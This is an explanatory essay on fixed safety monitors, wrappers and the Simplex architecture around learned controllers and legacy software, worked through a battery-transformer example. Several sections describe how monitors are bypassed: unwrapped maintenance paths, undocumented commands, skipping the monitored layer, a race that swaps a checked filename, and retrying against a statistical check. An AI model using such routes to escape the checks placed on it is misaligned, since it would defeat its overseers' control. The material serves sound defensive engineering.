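# Fixed safety monitors around learned controllers and legacy devices, and the paths that bypass them

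## What a wrapper is and why its monitor is fixed

A safety wrapper is a small mechanism that encloses a component nobody can fully verify, and checks, alters or blocks what passes between that component and the rest of the system. Control engineers build wrappers around neural networks that drive vehicles or run machinery. Software engineers build them around programs that arrive without source code, and grid operators build them around devices that predate most of the threats they now face. Some designs for safe AI apply the same idea to general AI systems. The wrapper leaves the wrapped component unchanged. Confidence in the two together rests on the wrapper, and covers only the traffic that passes through it.

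Engineers use a wrapper when a component is useful but they cannot verify it or cannot change it. Learned controllers are hard to verify because their behaviour, usually produced by a neural network, comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Ordinary safety engineering compares each part with a written functional specification. For a learned part, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification is a set of training examples, and no such set covers every combination of inputs. Formal methods can prove a few narrow properties, such as resistance to slight changes in an image, but they do not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing, which can miss unexpected faults. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on the snow behind the bears, and a test set that also showed bears in snow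 would not reveal this. The National Academies concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

Old equipment poses a different problem. Engineers may understand its behaviour well, but the manufacturer has closed, nobody has the source code, or the device can't be out of service long enough to be replaced. Meeson, Boone and colleagues (1997), in *Analysis of Secure Wrapping Technologies*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the US military research agency DARPA, judged that wrappers were perhaps the only viable way to add security to software that nobody maintained any longer. They also considered such software a liability that belonged high on the list for replacement.

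### The parts of a wrapper

A 1995 workshop proposed wrapping commercial software but left the idea vague, so Meeson and colleagues defined a wrapper as an adapter plus an encapsulation mechanism. The adapter adds a function at a key external interface of the program. The encapsulation binds the adapter to the program and protects both, so that the adapter stays attached and outside traffic can reach the program only through it. Wrapping must also leave the program unchanged, so the adapter has to fit the existing interface. Without encapsulation, an adapter checks only the traffic that happens to pass through it, and the 1997 study found that the encapsulation available at the time was weak.

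Some adapters keep logs, and others encrypt messages or translate an old protocol into a new one. The monitor is the part that matters for safety, because its fixed, non-learned logic determines whether a signal or command may pass.

A path is any route by which the wrapped component, or an outsider, can affect the equipment or the monitor. Paths include network connections, switches that a technician can operate by hand, and files that change the monitor's settings. An unwrapped path is one with no monitor on it.

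### A battery behind a transformer

An invented installation makes these terms concrete. A large battery feeds the grid through a transformer. A learned controller decides how hard the battery works by choosing its power P, a number from 0 (idle) to 1 (full power). The transformer heats up under load and must stay at or below 110 °C. If P stays constant, the transformer's temperature tends to

T∞ = 30 + 120P² °C

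with a time constant of 60 minutes. From a starting temperature T₀, the temperature after t minutes is

T(t) = T∞ + (T₀ − T∞) · e^(−t/60),

so the gap between the present temperature and the final one shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size every hour.

At full power (P = 1), the transformer eventually reaches 150 °C, far over the 110 °C limit. At P = 0.81 it settles at about 109 °C, so the battery can run at that level indefinitely. At full power, the transformer takes about 66 minutes to reach the limit from a cold start at 30 °C, but less than five minutes if it has already settled at 107 °C from running at P = 0.8.

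Five paths lead to the equipment or to the monitor:

- The set-point line carries the controller's choice of P to the inverter, the power electronics that drive the battery.
- The vendor's remote connection lets the manufacturer's engineers send commands to the inverter from their own offices.
- The local panel lets a technician on site set the power by hand.
- The temperature sensor line brings the transformer's temperature to the monitor.
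- Configuration updates change settings in the inverter or the monitor, including the limit that the monitor enforces.

Only the set-point line has a monitor. The simplest monitor would refuse any P above 0.81, and a few lines of algebra would then prove that the controller can never overheat the transformer through that line. The proof would not cover an engineer who sets P to 1 over the remote connection. A false temperature reading does damage without reaching the inverter, because it leads a monitor that relies on temperature to approve the wrong commands.

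### The reference monitor

The idea of a single compulsory checkpoint comes from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to let users with different security clearances share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that a hostile user who could write programs might take over such a computer's operating system. The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

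Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that users can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it; if some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. For certification, Anderson also called for proof that nobody can circumvent the mechanism, and later lists often make this a separate requirement. The distinction matters for the battery because its monitor could check every command on the set-point line and still leave the remote connection open.

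The HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, a commercial system of the day, shows how a design can fail these requirements while appearing to meet them. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the supervisor is itself counted as the reference monitor, Anderson answered, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

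Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the best-known statement of the principle of complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal operation. The battery's remote connection and configuration updates are for maintenance, and the wrapper covers neither. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since circumstances change. For example, an approval of full power that was right when the transformer was at 30 °C is wrong 70 minutes later.

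The same paper explains why the checking mechanism should be small. A design error that opens an unwanted route does not show up in normal use, because users do not normally try such routes. Someone has to find it by reading the software line by line and inspecting the hardware, which is practical only for a small and simple design. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around an object, with a door and a guard at the door. In a wrapper, the encapsulation is the wall and the monitor is the guard.

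A safety monitor's task is harder than a reference monitor's, however. Anderson's mechanism looks up a permission in a table of users and files, while the battery's monitor has to predict what a command will do to a transformer, so its designers need a model of the transformer. Anderson's panel also assumed physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Those assumptions are much less reliable at an installation where anyone on site can touch the control panel and a sensor line may break.

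Anderson argued in the 1972 report that a system not designed to be secure from the start had little chance of becoming secure by retrofit. A wrapper is a retrofit, so the argument applies to all wrappers. It is strongest when the component and the monitor share a computer, because the component may then have many ways to reach the monitor. It is weaker when the monitor is a separate box on the cable to a machine, provided that the machine has no other cable.

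### Why the monitor does not learn

If the battery's monitor were itself a neural network trained to recognise dangerous commands, it would be as hard to vouch for as the controller, and both networks might fail under the same unusual conditions. A monitor that kept learning in service would be worse, because the controller's commands would become part of its training data, giving the controller a way to influence the monitor.

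Designers keep the monitor's logic fixed, although its decisions can vary with conditions. For example, a fixed monitor can allow P = 1 at 30 °C and refuse it at 107 °C. Designers leave the controller unverified and restrict what it can do. Control engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its purpose as constraining the learned controller's operational authority rather than making the controller fully verifiable.

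A fixed monitor is useful in practice because learned controllers need retraining. Learned systems in open environments keep encountering things that were absent from their training data, and the National Academies found that their developers need a standing process of data collection and retraining to deal with them. Each retraining in effect produces a new controller, so a safety argument about the controller would have to be redone each time, whereas an argument about the monitor can remain valid.

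Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this separation actually holds. One common way of checking breaks it. Suppose a monitor runs a statistical test on each proposed command and wrongly admits an unsafe one with probability α. A controller that tries again after every refusal gets many chances. If the test errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is

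1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

With α = 0.05, this is 0.40 for ten proposals and 0.92 for fifty. The controller need not be malicious, since many planners normally retry.

The remedy is for the monitor to certify a set of admissible commands, whatever the controller proposes. Unsafe commands include any that would leave the fallback controller unable to keep the system safe. The fallback is the simple controller that takes over when the monitor refuses a proposal. If every command in the set is safe, no controller can choose an unsafe one from it, but if even one is unsafe, some possible controller would pick it. The worst-case probability of executing an unsafe proposal at a given step therefore equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe command. Wan and colleagues add up these probabilities over all the steps of a run, plus a residual term for the chance that the design-time analysis fails,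 to get an upper limit on the probability of breaking the safety requirement.

For the battery, with one decision a minute and a risk of at most one in a million that the set is wrong at any step, a day of operation adds at most 0.00144 to the total. This limit does not depend on the controller, so it stays the same even if the operator retrains or replaces the controller, or an attacker takes it over halfway through the day. The rule P ≤ 0.81 has the right form for such a guarantee because the interval from 0 to 0.81 is fixed before the controller proposes anything, and retries do not widen it.

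The theorem depends on a no-bypass assumption, which is that the wrapped component can reach the equipment only through the monitor. In the model, every action the equipment carries out is either an admitted proposal or an action from the fallback controller. A power level that the vendor's engineer sets remotely is neither, so the theorem does not apply to it. Under the same assumption, the component cannot influence the certified set with information outside the record that the monitor observes.

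How strictly a monitor must avoid learned information is disputed. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, agree that learned components are inherently unverifiable, and report that safety certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using their outputs. They still propose a self-driving car whose safety layer takes lane boundaries from a learned detector but checks for obstacles with a verifiable method. They justify this by arguing that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs, so a fault in one should not spread to the other. The concession is limited, since the decision logic remains fixed, but someone has to establish that the two kinds of detection are independent and keep them so when engineers later change the software.

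### What a fixed rule costs

Bansal and colleagues wanted the concession because simple monitors are often too cautious. In the earlier design they set out to improve, the safety layer could respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping the car completely, and its caution could substantially degrade the car's performance even when the learned part had no fault. The rule P ≤ 0.81 is also too cautious, because it forbids full power even from a cold start, when more than an hour of it would do no harm. A monitor that reads the temperature could permit that hour, but it would depend on the sensor line.

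A fixed monitor also enforces only its specification. In the earlier car design, the obstacle detector provably finds an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee does not cover anything lower, however dangerous it may be to hit. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, may lead to false confidence in the whole system.

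The battery's rule could fail in this way without any fault or attack. If the 30 in the temperature formula is the temperature of the surrounding air, and a heatwave raises it to 40 °C, the transformer settles at about 119 °C when P = 0.81. The monitor still passes the command, as its designers proved it would. To correct the rule, they have to change the monitor and revisit the safety argument, which they wouldn't have to do for a change to the controller.

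## Checking signals at a component's interfaces

The battery's rule came from a formula for the transformer, but engineers who buy a program off the shelf rarely have anything so exact. The supplier's description may be incomplete or wrong, and the supplier did not design the program for their particular system. In the early 2000s, researchers at Newcastle and City universities in Britain developed *protective wrapping* for such cases. An adapter checks every message that enters or leaves the component against constraints that the system's designers wrote. When a message breaks a constraint, the adapter may correct, replace or block it, or alert an operator.

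### Writing constraints from the outside

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2001), in *On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items*, called these rules *acceptable behaviour constraints*. They record what the designers believe the component and the rest of the system should and should not do to each other. Designers can draw them from the supplier's specification, from their own specification of what they need, which is usually narrower, and from other users' bug reports. de C. Guerra, Rubira and colleagues (2004), in *A Dependable Architecture for COTS-Based Software Systems using Protective Wrappers*, advise testing each candidate component and recording which inputs the tests covered. Designers can then set a constraint at the limits of what has been tested, which may be much narrower than the limits the supplier permits.

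Popov and colleagues illustrated the method with a small boiler whose controller comes from an outside supplier. They listed eleven kinds of cue (signs that something may be wrong), six in messages to the component and five in messages from it. Some cues are plain errors, such as a garbled message, or a command to turn the burner off while the temperature is low and falling. Others are only grounds for suspicion, such as a temperature that is changing faster than it did in any test of the controller, or one near a value at which other users have reported trouble. The designers can let the adapter act on suspicion because they cannot look inside the component to find out whether something is wrong.

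The constraints protect the component as well as the system around it. A broken sensor might report a negative pressure, and the controller's documentation might not define how the controller responds to one. *Protective Wrapping of Off-the-Shelf Components* (van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues, 2005) describes a version of the boiler in which the adapter can pass on a zero instead, or repeat the last valid reading so that the controller's input changes less abruptly. If the boiler then goes on working as specified, the adapter has *masked* the error. When an adapter can't mask an error, it may still achieve *graceful degradation*, worse but acceptable behaviour such as turning the burner off.

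Suppose the battery's engineers put an adapter of this kind on the temperature sensor line. By the formula given earlier, the transformer's temperature changes at

(T∞ − T) / 60 °C per minute.

The temperature rises fastest at full power from a cold start, at (150 − 30)/60 = 2 °C a minute. It falls fastest from 110 °C with the battery idle, at about 1.3 °C a minute. A reading that jumps by 20 °C in one minute must therefore be wrong, and the adapter can repeat the previous reading instead.

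The adapter can hold a reading only briefly. If the battery is running at full power from a cold start, a reading held for ten minutes is already 18 °C too low. The adapter needs a time limit, after which it stops masking the fault and cuts the power. Van der Meulen and colleagues make the same point about the boiler, where the wrapper can start with a mild response and escalate to a shutdown if the trouble persists.

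A sensor that sticks at 60 °C on its own is worse, because its readings are in range and never change too fast, so the adapter detects no fault. If a monitor that relies on those readings allows full power, the transformer reaches its limit about 49 minutes after it passes 60 °C. These checks test whether a value is reasonable, and van der Meulen and colleagues point out that they cannot flag a reasonable value that is false.

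Designers can tighten a constraint to catch more errors, but this also causes more false alarms. If the battery's adapter rejected any rise above 1 °C a minute, it would detect some slower faults, but it would also reject correct readings for the first 42 minutes of every full-power run from cold. Each false alarm replaces normal operation with something worse. Designers usually don't know how often missed errors or false alarms will happen, so they can't be sure that a given check makes the system more dependable.

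Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, applied checks to the outputs of thousands of programs written to the same specifications for a programming contest. The checks helped most with unreliable programs and relatively little with more reliable ones. A wrapper is therefore likely to add least to a component with a long record of good service, at least while the component's conditions of use stay the same.

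### The steam boiler study

In *Wrapping the Future* (2004), Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky reported a trial of protective wrapping on a simulated coal-fired boiler that had to meet a changing demand for steam. (This is Tom Anderson of Newcastle, not the author of the 1972 report on the reference monitor.) They used an industrial-grade simulation supplied by the engineering company Honeywell because experiments on a working boiler would have been dangerous. The simulation centred on a PID controller, a standard device that sets its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing.

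The researchers treated the controller as a black box and ignored what they could have learned about its workings. They also lacked its full external specification, which they thought made the exercise more realistic. They used limited information about the boiler to write an approximate specification, expressed as acceptable behaviour constraints. The wrapper repeatedly checked the controller's inputs and outputs against these constraints.

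It looked for three classes of error cue:

- a signal that was missing;
- a signal that broke a constraint, usually by going out of range;
- a signal that oscillated too widely or too fast.

The quantities that mattered most for safety were the steam pressure and the drum level, which is a measure of the mass of water in the boiler's drum. Too much pressure can burst the boiler. Too little water exposes the tubes to heat stress, and too much can carry over into the steam and cause corrosion.

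When the wrapper found an error, it could not return the controller to an earlier healthy state, because that would have required access to the controller's internals. It had to move the system forward from where it was, using one of three actions. *Reset* replaced the signal with a normal value and alerted the operator. *Wait* gave the error time to disappear, then sounded an alarm, waited again, and shut the system down if the error was still there. *Shut down* stopped the system at once and sounded the alarm. A fixed rule matched errors to actions:

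| Where the wrapper found the error | Action |
|---|---|
| Any output of the controller | Reset |
| Configuration controls | Reset |
| Any input except drum level and steam pressure | Wait |
| Drum level or steam pressure, excessive oscillation | Wait |
| Drum level or steam pressure, any other error | Shut down |

The rule for outputs has no second stage, so if the controller fails permanently and keeps sending bad commands, the wrapper keeps substituting normal ones, and the boiler runs on fixed values while the demand for steam changes. Unless an operator steps in, protection then depends on the wrapper's input checks, which shut the boiler down once the pressure or water level leaves its permitted range. Anderson and colleagues said that a real plant could not adopt this or any other strategy without a proper safety analysis.

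To test the wrapper, they injected faults into the simulation. Some faults altered the signals by adding a constant bias or random noise, or by fixing a signal at its previous value or a random one. Others affected the controller's calculations by setting values briefly to zero or overwriting its control parameters. A preliminary look at the data indicated that the wrapper had been "very effective in reducing serious failures of the boiler system".

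That is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The paper does not report failure rates with and without the wrapper, or break results down by type of fault. The breakdown would matter because a signal stuck at its previous value may be present, in range and steady, so it is hard to see which of the three cues would catch it. In a talk on the study the same year, Anderson and colleagues showed the result of one kind of fault, illegal messages from the rest of the system. The process died while important variables kept rising or falling dangerously, but the slide did not indicate whether the wrapper was in place. A year later, van der Meulen and colleagues, who worked on the same research project, still listed error coverage and false-alarm rates as things to measure.

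The wrapper is also one more piece of software that can fail. It might corrupt a correct signal or miss an error it should have caught. Anderson and colleagues advised keeping wrappers as simple as possible. Van der Meulen and colleagues expected that, in a simple wrapper, bugs would matter less than the limits of the checks its designers had chosen.

### Where an adapter can go

In a simulation, engineers can place a wrapper across every signal they have drawn. Inside an ordinary computer they have to find somewhere to insert it, and the program's supplier has usually made no provision for one. In their 1997 study, Meeson and colleagues found four places that engineers could reach without the source code:

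- **Library calls.** Programs get many common functions from shared libraries. If the operating system connects a program to its libraries when the program runs, engineers can substitute a library of their own that offers the same functions. It checks each call and then hands it to the original. Older systems copied the library code into the program when the developer built it, which leaves nothing to substitute.
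- **Operating system calls.** To reach files, memory or the network, a program triggers a trap, which suspends it and passes control to the operating system. An adapter can take over the trap, inspect the request and then forward it. Debugging tools use the same mechanism.
- **Separate processes.** Some services, such as a graphical display, run as programs in their own right, and the operating system carries messages to and from them. An adapter can sit on those messages.
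- **Network proxies.** A firewall checks whatever passes between a local network and the outside world. It does not see traffic that stays inside.

Meeson and colleagues worked through one case in detail, in which a client program and a server had trusted each other on a closed network. Their owners wanted to move them to an open network, where strangers might pose as the client. The researchers designed an adapter for each end. The two adapters proved their identities to each other before passing on any request, and the original programs received only the messages they always had. A client without an adapter would be refused. The researchers could change the authentication scheme by swapping the adapters. They worked in a formal model of the system, so the result concerns how well the pieces fit together more than how well they resist an attacker.

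Their substitute library worked well because a library call shows which operation the program is requesting. A database query arrives as one call with the query in it. Further down, the same query may become dozens of operating system calls to read parts of files, mixed with calls from other requests. An adapter at that level has to reconstruct the query before it can check it, which is harder when nobody has defined exactly how queries translate into system calls. Engineers who need a record of such requests usually log everything and search it afterwards, when it is too late to block anything.

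The battery's set-point line is a high-level interface in this sense, since it carries P itself. An adapter on the pulses that switch the inverter's transistors would have to calculate P from the timing of the pulses.

Sometimes the right interface is inside the program, where an adapter can't be inserted. Meeson and colleagues gave the example of a database in which each user may see only certain rows and columns. An external adapter would have to interpret every query, look up the user's privileges, perhaps rewrite the query, and then remove forbidden data from the answer. They judged such an adapter to be nearly as complex as the database system and just as hard to verify.

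### How programs got past their adapters

The encapsulation was weak because, with most of the mechanisms the 1997 study examined, a program could bypass its adapter or become detached from it. All three causes the study described can occur without hostile intent.

The most direct cause is that a program may skip the layer where the adapter sits. Many database systems bypass the ordinary file services because they can read the disk faster directly. A program that normally calls a remote computer through a library may also use sockets, the more basic network functions underneath, and checks in the library do not apply to those calls. Placing the adapter at a lower layer makes it harder to bypass, but it can then interpret much less of the traffic.

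Meeson and colleagues described a way to combine the two levels. An adapter on the operating system's calls rejects every direct file operation, without having to interpret the operation's purpose. A substitute library sends the program's file requests to a separate process, which checks them. The arrangement may slow the program down noticeably, and its protection depends on how well the operating system keeps the two processes apart. It also assumes that the program can do without the lower layer. Meeson and colleagues left open whether anyone could protect the high-level network calls without cutting off the sockets entirely.

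A second cause is that the specification may leave out things the program can do. Bought-in software may have undocumented entry points, extra parameters that change what a function does, or debugging modes that expose more data and controls. Analysts who work from the specification will not find these. Popov and colleagues suggested looking for them systematically by comparing what a component provides with what the system requires of it. They treated a bug as one kind of unrequired function.

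The harm a hidden function does depends partly on how strictly the adapter defines an acceptable message. Suppose the battery's inverter has an undocumented test command that sets full power. An adapter that reads P out of each message and ignores the rest might let the command through. One that admits only messages consisting of a single number between 0 and 0.81 would stop it, even if the adapter's designers didn't know the command existed. However, the strict adapter will also reject harmless messages if the supplier changes the format.

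Upgrades are the third cause. A new version of a library or an operating system may disconnect an adapter without visibly affecting ordinary programs. Operators may not notice that an adapter that reports intrusions has been disconnected, because it also reports nothing when there are no intrusions. Meeson and colleagues found no easy way to ensure that adapters stay attached or to warn users when they don't, and recommended careful control over changes to the entire platform. That control is hard to maintain when suppliers decide the timing of upgrades, and de C. Guerra and colleagues note that a new release of a bought-in component can force integrators to change the system around it.

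Given these weaknesses, Meeson and colleagues concluded that ordinary software maintenance could probably provide more assurance than a wrapper. A supplier can put the checks at the right internal interface and search the source code for paths that bypass them. Their case for wrapping was based on software whose suppliers would not or could not do this.

### Intercepting system calls

The operating system interface remained attractive to later designers because programs generally have to go through it to get a file or a network connection. Many built security tools that intercepted calls to the operating system. In 2003 Tal Garfinkel described problems with these tools. Such a tool has to keep its own record of the operating system's state, such as which file a name refers to, and that record can become inaccurate. Operating systems also offer several routes to the same resource, and a tool's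 designers may overlook one.

Robert Watson showed in 2007 that a program could defeat several such tools even when they intercepted every call. In the attack, a program asks to open a harmless file, whose name is stored in the program's own memory. The adapter reads the name and approves the request. Another part of the program, running at the same time, then overwrites the name with that of a forbidden file before the operating system reads it. The operating system opens the forbidden file, although the adapter approved only the harmless one.

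To fix this flaw, the system must act on exactly what the adapter checked. Designers can copy the request into memory that the program cannot alter, or have the operating system check the copy it is about to use. The battery's monitor could have the same flaw if it ran on the controller's computer and checked P in shared memory, and the inverter later read P from there. If the monitor is in a separate box on the set-point line, it can receive P, check its own copy and transmit that copy, so the controller cannot change P after the check.

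## Switching to a trusted fallback controller

After a monitor blocks a command, something still has to control the equipment. The steam boiler's wrapper could substitute a normal value or shut the plant down, but substituting a fixed value could crash a car in traffic, and an aircraft cannot shut down in flight. Control engineers therefore add a second controller, simple enough to verify, and have the monitor switch between the two. Lui Sha pioneered this arrangement, called the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running.

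A Simplex system repeats four steps:

1. The unverified controller reads the state of the equipment and proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller works out its own command from the same state.
3. The decision module, which is the monitor, determines whether the proposed command could take the equipment to a state from which the fallback could not rescue it.
4. If the proposal passes, the decision module sends it to the equipment. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command.

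The fallback only has to keep the system safe, so it can be much simpler than the unverified controller, which also has to perform well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this difference as fundamental. The battery's fallback sets P to 0, which always cools the transformer but earns the owner nothing.

### The safe set and the recoverable set

The *safe set* contains every state that breaks no safety limit. For the battery it is every transformer temperature up to 110 °C, and for a car facing a wall it is every position short of the wall, at any speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the safe set, but no driver could stop it in time.

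The decision module therefore works with a smaller set. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system inside the safe set. (Terms vary: Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set.) Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

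f(s, β(s)) ∈ R for every state s in R.

Here β(s) is the fallback's command in state s, and f gives the state one step later. If the fallback takes over inside R, the system is still in R after one step, and by the same reasoning after every later step.

Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated rover whose fallback begins by braking as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v at maximum deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, that is 20 cm. The researchers added 20 cm of clearance and 1 cm for obstacles that might stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. The rover is therefore recoverable at top speed only if the nearest obstacle is at least 41 cm away, while at a standstill 21 cm is enough. Which states are recoverable depends on the fallback as well as the rover, so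 if the fallback braked half as hard, the rover would need 61 cm at top speed.

An artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes, has a much weaker fallback. It can stop the pump, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered. A patient can therefore be in a state that is safe but not recoverable, where blood glucose is normal now but will fall too low later even if the pump stops.

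### When to switch

The battery is an easier case. With P at 0, the transformer cools from any temperature in the safe set, so every safe state is recoverable if the fallback takes over at once. But suppose the monitor checks the temperature only every five minutes. The controller may choose full power just after a check, and nothing will stop it until the next one. Starting from temperature T, the transformer would by then have reached

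150 − (150 − T) · e^(−5/60) °C.

This must not exceed 110, so T must be at most

150 − 40 · e^(5/60) ≈ 106.5 °C.

The monitor switches to the fallback whenever it reads more than 106.5 °C. This keeps the transformer within its 110 °C limit. If the reading is 106.5 °C or less, the temperature cannot pass 110 °C before the next check, whatever the controller does. If the reading is higher, the fallback takes over and the temperature falls. In a full-power run from a cold start, the monitor reads 105.9 °C after 60 minutes and lets the battery continue. At the next check, it reads 109.4 °C and switches to the fallback.

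Any delay in switching adds to the interval between checks. If the inverter needs another minute to respond, the switching threshold drops to about 105.8 °C. Without that delay, the threshold would be 109.3 °C with a check every minute and 84 °C with a check every half hour. The worst case also has to include the weather. By the same formula, a transformer at full power in 40 °C air heats towards 160 °C, so one at 106.5 °C could reach 110.8 °C before the next check.

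Phan and colleagues list three ways to set the switching rule. The crudest multiplies the fastest change possible in any state by the time step and shrinks the recoverable set by that amount. The transformer can warm by at most 2 °C a minute, so this method would put the threshold at 100 °C and give up another 6.5 °C. The second method simulates the proposed command for one step. If the controller proposes P = 0.85 at 108 °C and the monitor holds it to that value for five minutes, the transformer reaches only 108.7 °C, so the monitor can allow a command that the fixed threshold would have blocked. The third method, used when the model is uncertain, computes every state the system might reach within the step and switches if any lies outside the recoverable set. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a version of this, real-time reachability, which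 looks as far ahead as the computing time allows.

### Returning control and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand, so one bad command could end the useful work. Returning control as soon as the temperature drops below the threshold can instead cause repeated switching. After the switch at 109.4 °C, the transformer cools to 103.0 °C in five minutes with the battery idle. The monitor then restores full power, and five minutes later the temperature is 106.8 °C and the battery is idle again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out machinery. They describe *latched* designs, in which the fallback stays in control until some further condition holds. If the battery idles until a check finds the transformer below 90 °C, it alternates between about 25 minutes at full power and 20 minutes idle.

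Phan and colleagues proposed two conditions for returning control to the learned controller. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control only if none of them would trigger another switch, or it can wait until the system is well away from the boundary, which for the rover meant 81 cm from the nearest obstacle. A poor choice between them reduces performance but not safety, because the switching rule applies again as soon as the learned controller regains control.

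They also used the time under the fallback to retrain the network. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands, which are not executed. A simulation computes what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. As with any fixed monitor, the safety proof still holds after the controller is retrained.

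In 10,000 runs of the rover, the monitor switched to the fallback 456 times, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a monitor from 1,000 starting points:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Ordinary training on three million more samples helped much less. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so some of the gain may come from the network learning that particular course. The network also still fails in 8 out of 1,000 runs, so it needs its monitor. For the artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately undertrained the network. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward.

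A network doesn't seem to learn which commands to avoid if a monitor silently corrects its mistakes during training. In an experiment on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced every unrecoverable command from some networks with the fallback's command and trained those networks on the replacement. They trained other networks on the unrecoverable command itself, with a penalty, and then ended the trial safely. The first group later produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and the second group in none.

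### Checking the fallback at run time

All of this assumes that engineers have verified the fallback in advance. If the equipment's behaviour and limits are linear, they can use a standard optimisation method to compute a fallback and a switching rule together. For other equipment there is no direct method. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed the need to verify the fallback, which in their design can be another neural network and can make mistakes.

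At each step the main controller proposes a single command. The fallback extends it into a plan by adding commands meant to bring the system to safety. The monitor then uses a model of the system to test whether the plan is *permanently safe*, meaning that the system stays in the safe set while it carries out the plan and afterwards repeats the last command forever. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and executes its first command. If the plan fails or the test takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the plan it stored earlier.

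The safety proof is by induction. The system must start with a stored plan that is permanently safe. After the system executes the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The monitor replaces the remaining plan only with one that has passed the test, so the system has a permanently safe plan stored at every step. The proof does not require either controller to be correct.

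A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem. In the aircraft simulations, where the starting plan was to fly in circles forever, such a monitor would keep the aircraft circling. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, on *transparency*. The main controller keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves some permanently safe plan available, the fallback finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every permanently safe plan. Real components can at best come close to meeting these conditions.

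In one case study, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot arrived, and they all stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required 1.7. In another, groups of simulated F-16 fighters flew towards the same point. Their fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft at a time. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart and pushed them much further off their routes than Black-Box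 Simplex, which let them pass at 1,600 feet.

A margin of half a foot is meaningful only in a simulation, where the monitor's model matches the aircraft exactly. With the proof, safety depends on the accuracy of that model rather than on the fallback. In the robot study, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor noise and outside disturbances by computing every position each robot might reach, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop. They did not do the same for the aircraft, whose motion is far harder to bound.

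More recent work addresses the fallback and the states from which it can recover. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers how to construct a fallback for systems that move between several modes of operation, each with linear behaviour. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that a Simplex monitor can be only as permissive as the region its designers have certified, which may be much smaller than the true recoverable set. To leave the unverified controller more room, they give a mobile robot several fallbacks, construct the safe regions at run time to suit the context, and switch between fallbacks. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and when its main controller had learned by imitating examples.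 Engineers still have to devise a new switching rule for each use, as noted in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, which applies Simplex to two deep-learning systems.

### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

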